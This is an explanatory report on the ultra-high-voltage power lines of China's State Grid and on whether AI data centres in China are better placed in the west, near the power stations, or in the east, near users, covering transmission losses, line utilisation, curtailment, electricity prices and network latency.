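# State Grid's ultra-high-voltage lines and where China puts its AI data centres

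## What are State Grid's ultra-high-voltage lines, and what do they carry?

State Grid Corporation of China is the state-owned company that builds and runs the electricity grid in most of the country. It serves more than 1.1 billion people in 26 provinces and regions, according to its annual social-responsibility report (国家电网, *社会责任报告*, 2026). Its ultra-high-voltage (UHV) lines run at 1,000 kilovolts (kV) of alternating current, or at ±800 kV or more of direct current. They carry electricity over long distances from the coalfields, deserts and rivers of the west and north to the regions that use most of it, such as the Yangtze delta.

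Since 2021 Chinese policy has also tried the opposite, putting data centres in the west beside the power stations and sending the data east over fibre. Both approaches are meant to reduce curtailment, which is wind or solar output that plants could have generated but turned down because the grid could not take it. *从三个“新”看前三季度全国能源形势* (王, 2026) reports that the National Energy Administration, the government's energy regulator, expects computing to use 800 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2030, about 6 percent of the country's electricity. Training is the long computation that produces an AI model, and inference is running the finished model to answer requests.

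Much of China's coal lies in Shanxi, Inner Mongolia, Shaanxi and Xinjiang, the best wind and sun are on the northern deserts and plateaus, and the great rivers lose most of their height in the mountains of the south-west, while most of the population and industry is far away on the plains and coast to the east. In the early 2000s the east brought in more than a hundred million tonnes of power-station coal a year on railways close to their limit, according to 国家电网's *从山西出发，我国特高压20年了，发生了哪些故事？* (2026), a company history. State Grid proposed to burn the coal near the mines and send the electricity instead. It broke ground on the first UHV line, from Shanxi to Hubei, in August 2006.

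### Why the voltage is so high

The power a line carries is its voltage multiplied by its current, so raising the voltage lets it carry the same power with less current. The heat lost in the wires is the current squared times their resistance. For the same power, doubling the voltage therefore halves the current and cuts the loss to a quarter.

A new UHV direct-current line is usually rated at 8 gigawatts (GW). One conductor is held at 800 kV above earth and the other at 800 kV below it, so the voltage between them is 1,600 kV and the line needs 5,000 amperes to carry 8 GW. A ±500 kV line needs 8,000 amperes to carry the same power, and 1.6 times the current produces 2.56 times the heat in the same wires. If each conductor has a resistance of 10 ohms from end to end, a round figure for some 2,000 km of heavy cable, the ±800 kV line loses 2 × 5,000² × 10 watts, or 500 megawatts, about 6 percent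 of what it carries. The ±500 kV line loses 1,280 megawatts, or 16 percent, and would need about two and a half times as much metal in its wires to reduce the loss to 6 percent.

Direct current suits long links because it avoids two problems with alternating current. China's alternating current runs at 50 cycles a second, and a long line charges and discharges like a capacitor in each cycle, so part of the current delivers no power to the other end. The line's inductance also limits how much power it can carry before the grids at its two ends lose synchronisation, and that limit falls as the line gets longer. A direct-current line can connect grids that aren't synchronised.

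A direct-current line needs a converter station at each end. At the sending end, transformers step up the voltage and stacks of electronic switches called thyristors turn alternating current into direct current. The receiving station does the reverse, and filters smooth out the distortion that the switching causes. On the Shaanbei-Anhui line, which opened in June 2026, the power enters Anhui's 500 kV network at Hefei and leaves on eight ordinary lines for cities such as Anqing and Tongling (戴, 2026, *延安送电大别山 西电东送再添战略大动脉*). Converter stations are expensive, so direct current is economical only over long distances, and the lines rarely deliver power to places along the way.

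Alternating-current UHV lines suit meshed networks within a region because substations can tap them wherever it is useful. These networks gather power from many plants, distribute what the direct-current lines bring in, and provide another path when one line fails. Shandong now has two linked rings of them. The newest part, which opened in October 2026, carries nuclear, wind and solar power out of the Yantai-Weihai area, according to *烟威1000千伏特高压交流输变电工程竣工投产* (贾, 2026). The original Shanxi-Hubei line is also alternating current, and carries surplus hydropower north in the wet season and coal power south in the dry season.

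### The size of the network

At the end of 2025 China had 46 UHV projects in service and 370 GW of cross-province transmission capacity, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). Global Transmission Report lists 22 alternating-current and 24 direct-current projects, with more than 62,000 km of line in total. State Grid owned 42 of the projects, including all 22 alternating-current projects and 20 of the 24 direct-current ones. By November 2026 State Grid's count had reached 44.

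Neither the 370 GW nor the 340 GW figure is the capacity of the UHV lines alone. The 370 GW figure is for cross-province capacity, which counts transfers between provinces in any direction. State Grid reports 377 GW for its own system, so the 370 GW is probably the company's number rounded down, not a national total. The official 340 GW figure is the capacity of the routes from western sources to eastern and southern users, including routes that State Grid does not run. 王 gives the 340 GW right after a count of 25 UHV direct-current lines, as if it were their combined capacity, but 25 lines at 8 GW each come to only 200 GW. The rest must travel at lower voltages or as alternating current.

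China's regions sent each other 998.4 TWh of electricity in 2025 (郭, 2026, *新能源几乎包揽全国新增用电，“十五五”能源转型重点明确*). That is still only a little under a tenth of national consumption.

State Grid plans to invest up to 4 trillion yuan between 2026 and 2030, 40 percent more than in the previous five years (IEA, *15th Five-Year Plan for Power Grid Development*, 2026). It aims to open 15 more UHV direct-current lines and raise its cross-province capacity by 35 percent (安 and 戴, *新华鲜报丨我国特高压外送迎来首个“万亿级”省区*, 2026). These aims are roughly consistent, since fifteen 8 GW lines would add 120 GW, and 35 percent of 377 GW is 132 GW.

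Enerdata's *China plans 15 new ultra‑high voltage transmission lines by 2030* (2026) incorrectly states that the new lines will connect "around 200 GWh/year" (gigawatt-hours per year) of renewable power. A single 8 GW line at full load carries 200 GWh in 25 hours. The figure almost certainly began as 200 GW a year of new wind and solar capacity, the target in Enerdata's *China's State Grid plans US$574bn power grid upgrade by 2030* (2026), published a month earlier. That target would be a slowdown from the 330 GW of wind and solar that State Grid's territory added in 2025.

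### One line in full: Hami to Chongqing

The Hami-Chongqing line runs from the Barkol converter station in the Gobi of eastern Xinjiang through Gansu, Shaanxi and Sichuan to Yubei in Chongqing, a south-western municipality with little coal of its own. It opened on 10 June 2025, is 2,260 km long, operates at ±800 kV, is rated at 8 GW and cost 28.6 billion yuan (刘 and 孙, 2025, *哈密-重庆±800千伏特高压直流输电工程投产送电*). The power stations that supply it have a capacity of 14.2 GW, of which 10.2 GW is wind, solar panels and solar-thermal plant and 4 GW is coal. Global Energy Monitor's *Hami-Chongqing UHV Transmission Line power station* lists the four coal units at Barkol.

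State Grid expects the Hami-Chongqing line to deliver 36 TWh a year, a fifth to a quarter of Chongqing's consumption. Deliveries have so far been below that rate. In the nearly fourteen months to 30 July 2026, Chongqing received just over 30 TWh, according to Xinhua's *Chongqing end of Hami-Chongqing ±800 kV UHV DC power transmission project receives* (2026).

Most of the shortfall dates from 2025, probably because the line started in two stages. The total was only 10 TWh on 30 December, according to 李 and 张 (2025) in *电力“高速”越天山 重庆累计消纳“疆电”突破100亿千瓦时*. Each pole of a ±800 kV station normally has two 400 kV converters in series. The builders planned to switch on the lower pair in June 2025 and the upper pair in December, according to an earlier report, 李 and 张 (2025), *疆电入渝”特高压直流输电线路工程重庆段全线贯通*. With the lower pair alone, the line has half its voltage and so half its power, 4 GW, or 96 GWh a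 day. Its best day in 2025 was close to 100 GWh. By the following July the record was 145 GWh, more than the lower pair could have carried. Zheng (2025), in *UHV line addresses imbalance in energy map*, called the line "fully operational since June", but the daily records fit the two-stage plan better.

### Why coal travels with the wind

Wind, solar and solar-thermal plants make up 72 percent of the capacity behind the Hami-Chongqing line, but State Grid says clean energy supplies only a little over half of the electricity sent. Both figures can be right because solar panels produce nothing at night, while coal units can run at any hour. If renewables and coal each supply half of 36 TWh, the renewable plants run at an average of a fifth of their capacity and the coal units at about half. News reports often quote the capacity share, which makes the electricity seem cleaner than it is.

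Planners pair coal with wind and solar for practical reasons. Chongqing needs power on still winter evenings, when 10.2 GW of wind and solar may yield very little, and a line that cost 28.6 billion yuan is a poor investment if it idles through the night. Thyristor converters also need a stable alternating voltage at the sending end to switch properly, and the heavy spinning generators of a coal plant hold that voltage steadier than ordinary wind and solar equipment does. Storage and newer electronics can take over part of this work. The government's power plan for 2026-2030, *新型电力系统建设“十五五”规划* (2026), provides for lines that carry only renewable power just as trials, and treats coal as a supporting and balancing source, so most lines that open before 2030 will probably still draw on coal plants.

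安 and 戴 reported in November 2026 that clean energy had reached nearly 60 percent of what the cross-region UHV direct-current lines carry, the latest figure for the network as a whole. Coal supplies the other 40 percent, roughly. The clean share was also "nearly 60 percent" in 2024, when these lines carried about 420 TWh of clean energy, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China Puts 45 Ultra-high-voltage Projects into Operation* (2025), a reprint from the People's Daily. "Clean" includes hydropower, which is almost all that the lines from the big south-western dams carry. Those lines raise the average well above the clean share on the northern lines.

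At the other extreme, Inner Mongolia's UHV lines have sent out just over 1,000 TWh since 2016, more than any other province's, but only a little over 20 percent of that was clean. The region had far less wind and solar in the earlier years, so the current share is probably higher. The newer northern lines are usually said to carry "over 50 percent" clean power, but that is mostly a design figure, and published meter readings are hard to find. The claims for the Gansu-Shandong line are inconsistent. The People's Daily put clean sources at more than half of its electricity, while Sxcoal's *Gansu UHV lines send 50+ TWh of power east in 2026* (2026) puts renewables at "over 40%" of its capacity. Wind and solar plants run for fewer hours than coal plants, so their share of the energy should be lower than their share of the capacity.

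### How full the lines are

Dividing the energy sent by the hours in the period gives the average power, which can then be set against the rating.

| Line | Period | Energy sent (TWh) | Average power (GW) | Rating (GW) | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical new line, as designed | One year | 36 | 4.1 | 8 | 51% |
| Hami-Chongqing | 10 June to 30 December 2025 | 10 | 2.1 | 8 | 26% |
| Hami-Chongqing | 30 December 2025 to 30 July 2026 | 20 | 3.9 | 8 | 49% |
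| Gansu-Shandong | 1 January to 27 August 2026 | 28.9 | 5.0 | 8 | 63% |
| Gansu-Hunan | 1 January to 27 August 2026 | 21.81 | 3.8 | 8 | 48% |
| Inner Mongolia's eight lines | 2025 | 188.6 | 21.5 | 48.7 | 44% |

The designers therefore intend roughly half of a line's capacity to be used. If Hami-Chongqing really had only 4 GW available in 2025, it too used about half its capacity from the start.

State Grid lists Gansu-Shandong at 8 GW, and Gansu-Hunan, in service since 2017, has the same rating, but the two lines carry very different amounts of electricity. On its best days, Gansu-Shandong carries more than 190 GWh, close to its daily maximum of 192 GWh. The difference between the lines seems to come almost entirely from the summer. Sxcoal reported that Gansu-Shandong ran at full capacity for 72 days. If those were full days, they account for 13.8 TWh, and the line averaged about 3.8 GW over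 the rest of the period, the same as Gansu-Hunan. In its summer run, Gansu-Hunan carried more than 100 GWh a day for 57 days, a level that requires an average of only 4.2 GW.

Sxcoal gave no reason for the weaker summer in Hunan. It may be due to competition from a second 8 GW line, from Ningxia, which began supplying the province in October 2025. Another possible reason is a limit that often restricts older lines, where the plants at the sending end cannot supply enough power to fill the line or the receiving grid could not withstand suddenly losing 8 GW.

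Demand in the east largely determines how busy the lines are. The Ningxia-Zhejiang line ran at full power for 26 days at the height of summer 2026, when Zhejiang's load reached a record 136 GW (孔, *西电入浙”三大特高压工程累计输电量突破9000亿千瓦时*, 2026). In a mild season the line has spare capacity, but the power stations at the far end do too. A line that is half empty over the year may still have little space when western solar output peaks, because at noon the panels behind it compete for the same 8 GW. The receiving province also has panels of its own. The Zhejiang city of Ningbo alone has more than 10 GW of small-scale solar, according to People's Daily's *China's investment in new-type power grids expected to exceed 5 trillion yuan* (2026).

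## Is it better to send the power east or the data centres west?

A data centre beside the solar panels needs no capacity on a crowded transmission line. That is the idea behind East Data, West Computing, the national programme that steers data centres to eight hub regions. The government published the plan as *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案* (2021) and completed the layout in February 2022, with ten data-centre clusters inside the eight hubs. Four hubs are close to large numbers of users: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze delta, the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao area and Chengdu-Chongqing. The other four, Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, have renewable power and a suitable climate. Jin (2022), in *China Gives Go-Ahead for Eight Computing Hubs, Mainly in Country's West*, counts five western hubs because he includes Chengdu-Chongqing, which the plan groups with the regions of heavy demand.

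Under the plan, the four resource-rich hubs take work that doesn't need a quick response, such as background processing, offline analysis, storage and backup. The other hubs serve users who need a quick response, and small centres inside the cities handle the most urgent work. The plan lists AI inference among the tasks that need a quick response but doesn't mention AI training, which has since become the main candidate for moving west. Sun Wei, a planning official, said in an interview on gov.cn, the central government's website, that the programme was launched because most data centres were in the east, where land and energy were running short.

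### How much cheaper is western power?

Wang Chaoyang, who runs Alibaba Cloud's data centres worldwide, estimates that a 1 GW data centre would spend about 5 billion yuan a year less on electricity in a low-price region than on the developed coast. chinapolicy reports this estimate in *the AI+ energy action plan*. At full load such a centre uses 8.76 TWh a year, so the saving implies a price gap of 0.57 yuan per kilowatt-hour (kWh). If the 1 GW covers only the computers, and cooling and other equipment add 30 percent, the gap falls to 0.44 yuan.

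Both gaps look too wide for ordinary tariffs. *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), gives prices as low as 0.19 yuan per kWh for small-scale solar power in the west and up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east. Generators receive these prices, and a data centre also pays grid charges. A gap of 0.24 yuan would save the 1 GW centre 2.1 billion yuan a year, less than half of Wang's figure. Even if the western centre paid 0.19 yuan and no grid charges, the coastal price would have to be 0.76 yuan to produce a gap of 0.57. Large industrial users on the coast usually pay less, roughly 0.6 to 0.7 yuan. Local subsidies could make up some of the difference, since some western cities have cut electricity prices for data centres by half or more. The 5 billion yuan is therefore best read as the saving at an unusually cheap site.

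The operator's saving is also larger than the country's. The Hami-Chongqing line cost 28.6 billion yuan and should deliver 36 TWh a year. Spread over 30 years at an interest rate of 5 to 8 percent, its construction adds 0.05 to 0.07 yuan to each kWh, and line losses add about another 0.01. If the price gap between west and east is 0.24 yuan per kWh, most of it comes from power being scarcer in the east, not from the cost of transmission. A company then has good reason to move its data centre west, but building another line makes just as much sense.

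### Two studies of moving the computing

In *Decarbonizing data centers through regional bits migration* (2025), Zhang, Li and Wang compared the two options on three routes. In their baseline, eastern data centres run on power that existing lines bring from the west. In the alternative, up to half of the computing moves to the western end and the data travels by fibre. They simulated a standard cooling system in each city's weather, then accounted for the line losses avoided and the electricity the data traffic would use.

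| Route | Heat removed per unit of cooling electricity, east to west | Energy saved per year | Change in carbon emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing to Inner Mongolia | 8.17 to 9.06 | 695 GWh (9.8%) | +1.16 million tonnes (+24.9%) |
| Guangzhou to Guizhou | 5.75 to 7.08 | 942 GWh (12.5%) | −0.36 million tonnes (−10.7%) |
| Shanghai to Sichuan | 7.05 to 6.75 | 320 GWh (4.8%) | −2.80 million tonnes (−79.6%) |

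All three routes save energy, but cooler air accounts for less of the saving than the programme's publicity suggests. On the Inner Mongolia route, cooler air saves 208 of the 695 GWh, and avoiding line losses saves nearly all the rest. Cooling is slightly less efficient in Sichuan than in Shanghai, so the whole saving on that route comes from avoiding line losses.

The carbon results depend mainly on which power stations supply each region. In the study's data, a kWh used in Inner Mongolia caused 917 grams of emissions, compared with 661 in Beijing, because coal dominates the Inner Mongolian grid. In Sichuan, with its hydropower, the figure was 112 grams, compared with 532 in Shanghai. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the Inner Mongolia route would begin to cut emissions once the difference between the two grids fell from about 255 grams to 85. New data centres at the hubs must now get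 80 percent of their power from renewables, up from 50 percent in 2021. That rule applies at both ends of the route, so it should shrink the increase in emissions but may not reverse it.

The energy savings also depend on the assumption that moving a gigabyte of data 700 km takes only 0.001 kWh. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.06 kWh, sixty times as much. In the first study, data traffic on the Guangzhou-Guizhou route uses about 13 GWh. At the higher rate it would use nearly 800 GWh, cancelling most of the saving. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth for modern long-distance fibre, and much AI work involves a lot of computing on little data, but the claim that moving data takes almost no electricity is less certain than it looks.

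Zhang and colleagues found no financial gain on any route, even with local subsidies, because they assumed that the western data centre would duplicate one that already exists in the east. They estimated that a duplicate using 114 GWh a year would cost $15.6 million a year, or about 0.9 yuan per kWh, which is more than any likely saving on electricity. They add that the conclusion changes if new data centres "need to be built anyway", as most of those for AI do. If computing uses 800 TWh in 2030, nearly four-fifths of that demand will have been added since 2025. Putting a new centre in the west instead of the east adds far less cost than building a duplicate.

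Qu and colleagues model where to put new data centres worldwide. Their model divides the world into more than 4,000 regions and, working hour by hour, chooses sites for the capacity forecast to be needed by 2030, within limits on power, water, land and fibre. Most work can go to any site with a round-trip delay of no more than 100 milliseconds, which allows a distance of about 7,900 km. They assume that 5 percent of computing must stay local and that a quarter of AI work can run anywhere at any time. They ran the model for 36 combinations of data-centre growth and climate policy.

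In the model, moving the computing lowered electricity costs by 17.3 to 20.4 percent and construction costs by 44 to 47 percent compared with expanding the energy supply around existing sites, and it avoided 34 to 67 GW of new transmission capacity. These figures are a poor guide to China, because the savings are largest where data centres wait years for a grid connection, and nearly 90 percent of the capacity that moves comes from the United States and Europe. More than 85 percent of the avoided transmission is in Europe and North America, which leaves at most 10 GW for the rest of the world, not much more than the capacity of one Chinese UHV line. China receives computing from elsewhere, and about 90 percent of what it receives can use the ordinary grid, because the country has recently built so much generation and transmission.

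### The case for the line

A line from the west serves every user at the eastern end. It can power air conditioners in July, and factories and homes if AI demand is lower than expected. The power supply built for a data centre in the desert may have no other use nearby. North-western data centres reach only 30 percent of their planned load by their fifth year, according to Yue Hao, an engineer at a State Grid subsidiary cited by chinapolicy.

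Eastern sites also keep companies near their customers and engineers. ASPI reports that western centres have struggled to attract skilled staff, and Zhang and colleagues list the difficulty and cost of hiring computer specialists locally as a practical obstacle. Neither source gives a figure for the cost. A large AI training centre needs few staff for the power it uses, so its staffing cost is probably small compared with its electricity bill. Staffing matters more for the ordinary business computing that the 2021 plan was designed for.

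Building times do not clearly favour either option. Wang Zesen of State Grid's research institute in northern Hebei says that a computing centre takes about eight months to build and the substation that supplies it takes three to five years. These times apply in both the east and the west, so a western site avoids the wait only if a local substation already has spare capacity or if the centre uses a green-power direct connection, a dedicated line from a wind or solar plant. Direct connections still cost more per kWh than subsidised grid power.

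A UHV line can take less time to build than the substation. The Hami-Chongqing line took under two years, not counting planning and approval. Construction began in August 2023, and the line opened in June 2025, at first with half its capacity. Articles about AI often cite the International Energy Agency's estimate of four to eight years for a transmission line, which is for advanced economies, as *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) makes clear.

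### How much power goes to waste

Curtailment has several causes. Lines out of a region may be full, and coal plants can't always turn down far enough to make room, especially in winter when many also supply heat. Global Energy Monitor (2026) also blames market rules that give plants and provinces little reason to adjust. 李, in *1360 号文与我国新能源消纳政策的系统性升级*, adds weak local networks that can't accept more small-scale solar. In Xinjiang the seasons make curtailment worse, because wind and solar output peaks in spring and autumn while demand peaks in winter and summer (梁, 于 and 李, 2026, *装机占比超60% 新疆新能源产业活力迸发*).

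刘's *2030年我国新能源消纳将达28亿千瓦以上* (2026) reports that China's grid used 94.6 percent of the available wind and solar power in 2025, 1.7 points less than the year before. The other 5.4 percent was curtailed. Curtailment has since risen. In the first quarter of 2026, the grid used 91.9 percent of the available wind power and 91.2 percent of the solar, according to 中财网's *新能源利用率分档目标出台* (2026). The solar figure matches the one in SMM's *PV 91.2%! National New Energy Grid Connection and Consumption in March 2026* (2026), which draws on the official monthly notice.

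The north-west uses a smaller share of its solar power than the country as a whole. At the end of 2025 solar utilisation was below 95 percent in all five north-western provinces and below 90 percent in Qinghai, Xinjiang and Gansu, according to 中财网's *西北新能源胜负在消纳 光伏利用率跌破90%倒逼系统升级* (2026), a financial news report. Those three provinces therefore wasted more than a tenth of their solar power.

ASPI gives a much higher figure, stating that curtailment in the west continues to "reach more than 30 percent", but this can't be true of the whole region. The five north-western provinces have 23 percent of the country's wind and solar capacity. If they had wasted 30 percent of their output and every other province had wasted nothing, the national rate would have been about 7 percent, well above the actual 5.4 percent. Curtailment could still be that high in a single province, most likely Tibet, which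 has a small and weakly connected grid. It could also be that high at a single plant, or across the region at noon on a sunny spring day.

### Why a data centre absorbs little of it

Suppose a region curtails wind and solar for 1,500 hours a year, and a new data centre there draws a constant 100 MW. The centre uses 876 GWh over the year's 8,760 hours. At most 150 GWh of that, about 17 percent, can be surplus power, because that is all it uses during the 1,500 surplus hours. Power stations have to generate the other 726 GWh when there is no surplus, and in the north-west at night those will often be coal plants.

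Batteries improve the result somewhat. *新疆：戈壁滩上绿能涌* (潘, 邱 and 杜, 2026) reports that Xinjiang's grid had 25.1 GW of storage at the end of September 2026, which could hold 88.9 GWh, or about three and a half hours at full power. A battery that could run the 100 MW data centre for that long would hold 350 MWh. If the surplus came in five-hour stretches on 300 days a year, the battery could charge fully once on each of those days and store another 105 GWh a year. The surplus would then provide up to 29 percent of the centre's electricity, before battery losses.

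An 8 GW line could carry at most 12 TWh in the same 1,500 hours, which is no more per gigawatt than the data centre uses. During the rest of the year, the line can run at low power when the west has nothing to spare, but the data centre still needs its full supply. In practice, lines are often full at noon already, and they carry less wind and solar power than their purpose suggests. Global Energy Monitor puts the share of wind and solar on the UHV direct-current lines at only about a fifth since 2021. That is consistent with State Grid's figure of "nearly 60 percent" for clean energy if most of the clean energy is hydropower.

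### The plans to 2030 choose both

The government's energy plan for 2026-2030, *新型能源体系建设“十五五”规划* (2026), would raise west-to-east transmission capacity from 340 GW to more than 420 GW. It also calls for the west to use more of its own power and lists computing among the industries that should locate near that power. The plan aims for the east to meet 70 percent of the growth in its energy use from its own region. That target covers all energy, including fuel, and much of the eastern supply will have to come from nuclear plants, offshore wind and rooftop solar.

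The companion plan for the power system accepts more wasted wind and solar power in exchange for growth. It sets minimum utilisation rates of 95, 90 or 85 percent, depending on the region, and aims for about 90 percent nationally, down from 94.6 percent in 2025. The energy plan expects wind and solar to supply 30 percent of the country's electricity in 2030. If national consumption is then about 13,300 TWh, as the official computing forecast implies, they would supply about 4,000 TWh. At 90 percent utilisation, another 440 TWh would be wasted, more than half of what computing is expected to use.

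The official rate will also miss some of the waste, because under the power plan it excludes curtailment at projects that use wind and solar power locally, such as direct connections. A data centre could build far more solar panels than it needs at noon and waste the excess power without changing the province's rate. 王 reports that provinces had approved only 12 direct-connection projects for computing by the end of September 2026, so the effect is small so far, but it will grow if the policy succeeds.

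Demand helps explain why the government wants both. chinapolicy puts the consumption of China's computing centres at 170 TWh in 2025, or 1.6 percent of the national total. Older estimates use other definitions and can be higher. Zhang and colleagues, for example, cite more than 200 TWh for 2021. The official forecast of 800 TWh in 2030 requires growth of 36 percent a year. It is also double the middle forecast that a government research institute made a year earlier, so it could easily be far off.

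A UHV line is designed to deliver about 36 TWh a year. Computing used nearly five lines' worth of electricity in 2025, and would need 22 lines' worth if its use reached 800 TWh. The increase alone, 630 TWh, equals the output of 17 or 18 lines, while State Grid plans to open 15 by 2030 to serve all users. These lines can't supply the whole increase, and data centres can't all move west because some computing has to stay near its users.

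### Xinjiang and Chongqing

Chongqing receives power from Xinjiang over the Hami-Chongqing line and plans to use computing there too. Under *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案*, which its government issued in June 2026, Chongqing companies are to help build a "Chongqing (Xinjiang)" computing base with clusters of ten thousand or more AI chips. Two separate fibre routes are to link it to the city. The base would add a site outside the eight national hubs mapped in 2021.

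The plan raises the AI computing available to Chongqing from 30,000 petaflops in 2025 to 100,000 in 2027. (A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second.) The plan gives no figure for electricity, but if each chip provides between 0.3 and 1 petaflop and draws about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling, the 2027 target needs roughly 100 to 330 MW, or 0.9 to 2.9 TWh a year. Even if all of the computing were in Xinjiang, that would be at most 8 percent of what the line should deliver, so the computing scheme adds to the line but is far too small to replace it.

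Xinjiang's power exports are also far larger than such a load. It sent out 79 TWh in the first half of 2026, a quarter more than a year earlier, and 35 percent of it came from renewables, mainly wind and solar, according to 张 and 杜 (2026) in *新疆上半年外送电量同比增长逾25%*. Its five export routes can carry 33 GW, and 梁 and colleagues report a plan for more than 60 GW by 2030. One of the new lines would run from southern Xinjiang to Sichuan and Chongqing. 梁 and colleagues described it in June as under accelerated construction, but 潘 and colleagues reported in November that it was still in preparatory work. Chongqing's computing targets fall due in 2027, so it may well be receiving data from Xinjiang before this second line is finished.

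## Which AI work can run far from its users?

Chongqing's plan to use computing in Xinjiang depends on whether the work can tolerate the delay over some 2,000 km of fibre. China's 2021 plan limits one-way latency, the time data takes to travel from sender to receiver, to 20 milliseconds (ms) for the large clusters and 10 ms for data centres inside cities. It assigns high-frequency trading, virtual reality and connected vehicles to the city data centres, and telemedicine, video calls and AI inference to the clusters. Both limits apply only "in principle", and the resource-rich hubs need only give offline work priority, so the plan doesn't ban inference there.

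A follow-up plan in December 2023 set network latency targets for the end of 2025 of 1 ms within a city, 5 ms within a region and 20 ms between hubs, initially in demonstration areas (中国日报网, *每日一词|国家算力网 national computing power network*, 2023). By May 2025 the hubs had largely reached the 20 ms target, according to the National Data Administration, which coordinates the programme (People's Daily, *“东数西算”枢纽节点智算规模占比超八成*, 2025). That target covers only the link between hubs. A user's request also crosses a local network, often a mobile one, which can add 10 ms or more.

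### How much delay distance adds

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 km per ms, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A signal takes 10 ms to cover 2,000 km of cable and 20 ms to go there and back. The official limit of 20 ms one way therefore allows 4,000 km of cable, enough in theory to link almost any two large Chinese cities.

Real routes are slower than a straight fibre. Cables follow roads and railways, and traffic between two telecom companies may detour through a distant exchange. Routers add little delay when idle but can hold data for many milliseconds when busy. The combined effect can be seen in the delays from Qingyang, the city in Gansu with the data-centre cluster for that province's hub. *“Token工厂”，为何是甘肃庆阳？* (陈, 2026) gives the delays to four regions, and the table compares them with the time light would need in a straight fibre to a main city in each.

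| From Qingyang to | Straight-line distance (km) | Light in fibre, one way (ms) | Reported delay (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chengdu-Chongqing (Chongqing) | 700 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei (Beijing) | 900 | 4.5 | 8 |
| Yangtze delta (Shanghai) | 1,400 | 7 | 12 |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao (Guangzhou) | 1,500 | 7.5 | 15 |

The delays are almost certainly one-way, though 陈 doesn't specify this. Even in a straight fibre, a round trip to Chongqing, Beijing or Shanghai would take at least 7, 9 or 14 ms respectively, which is longer than the reported delays. Detours and equipment therefore roughly double the minimum delay, but Qingyang still meets the 20 ms limit for all four regions.

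Hami in Xinjiang does not meet the official limit. Its delay to Chongqing is about 50 ms, according to China Daily's *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026). The cities are some 1,900 km apart, so a network as direct as Qingyang's would take 16 to 19 ms one way, or at most 38 ms for the round trip. The present route is slower than that whether the 50 ms is a one-way or a round-trip delay. The two fibre routes in Chongqing's plan could bring Hami within the limit.

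### Why capacity and price can matter more

Some customers still send their data by truck. Purple Mountain Laboratories' *东数西算算网协同调度业务场景白皮书* (2025), a white paper on linking the hubs, describes companies shipping hard disks or whole storage cabinets because the public internet is too slow and unreliable for very large datasets. A petabyte (a million gigabytes) takes 93 days to send at 1 gigabit per second. At 400 gigabits per second, the speed of the experimental network linking the eight hubs, it takes less than six hours if one customer has the whole link. A truck from Shanghai to Qingyang takes a day or two. The 12 ms of delay has almost no effect on these times.

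The amount of data to be sent varies greatly between AI tasks. A chat request is a few kilobytes of text, so sending it costs almost nothing. Ten trillion tokens (word fragments) of text for training a large language model come to about 40 terabytes, which a 1-gigabit-per-second link can still carry in under four days. Video collections and scientific data can be a hundred times larger, so the price of a fast link may determine where that work is done.

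Both national plans call for lower long-distance fees, and by early 2025 the government had opened nine public transmission channels on trial for small companies and research institutes. ASPI reports that many western data centres were built where fibre was scarce, so their operators had to spend more on transmission. ASPI gives no prices, so it is hard to judge how much of the electricity savings these costs offset.

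### Training needs its chips close together

Training can take place far from users because nobody is waiting for an answer, but the chips have to work together. At each step, tens of thousands of them calculate adjustments to the same model and then exchange the results, so one slow chip holds up the rest, as 刘, 杨 and 李 (2026) explain in *推理时代，中国算力的机会在哪里*.

Spreading a training run over several cities is possible but difficult. Purple Mountain Laboratories describe a system that trains models of up to about 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, across separate data centres with communication overhead of at most 10 percent. At two bytes per parameter, a full set of adjustments for a model that size is 200 gigabytes, which takes four seconds to send at 400 gigabits per second. Each training step would have to last about 40 seconds to keep the overhead within 10 percent,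 unless the sites exchanged data less often or while they were calculating. Within a modern training cluster, each chip often has its own 400-gigabit link. Companies therefore prefer to build one very large site, and such sites are easier to find in the west.

Such a site is hard on the local grid because its chips start and pause together, which makes their power demand swing sharply. One campus in Inner Mongolia handles training-related work, according to its operator, and Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that the campus's chips and related equipment can draw 221 megawatts. If half of that load paused at once, the grid would have to absorb a drop of about 110 megawatts in a fraction of a second. Wang Chaoyang of Alibaba Cloud warns that such swings can strain a local grid even where there is enough electricity over the year.

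Training is also vulnerable to disturbances in the power supply. A voltage dip lasting a millisecond can corrupt a model's parameters. According to chinapolicy, Yue Hao, the State Grid engineer, cites an Amazon estimate that a minute's interruption costs $5 million. That seems high for a training run. Epoch AI puts the cost of the Inner Mongolian campus at $8.4 billion, or about $4,000 a minute over four years, so an interruption would have to waste 21 hours of computing to cost $5 million. Operators usually lose much less than that because they save copies of the model regularly and restart from the latest one.

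Inference puts less strain on the network and the grid. Each copy of a finished model answers its own requests, and if one site fails, another can take over. Batch inference, such as summarising a million documents overnight, can go wherever power is cheap. Because the answers aren't needed at once, the operator can also group more requests together, which uses the chips more efficiently.

### Chat and agents have time to spare

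The delay that chatbot users notice most is the time to first token, the wait before the first word of the answer. *WANSpec* (Martin and Dogar, 2026) measured it for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, on Amazon's cloud. Martin and Dogar sent very short prompts from seven regions of the world to six regions every 15 minutes for three days, in August 2025 and again in January 2026, and collected more than 900,000 measurements.

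The typical wait was shortest when the model ran in the user's own region. But for requests from London, Virginia and Oregon, the wait that only one in 20 exceeded was shortest when the model ran on another continent. Connection times were stable, so queues for busy chips most likely caused the longest waits. At peak times, a data centre in western China with free capacity may answer sooner than a crowded one near the user.

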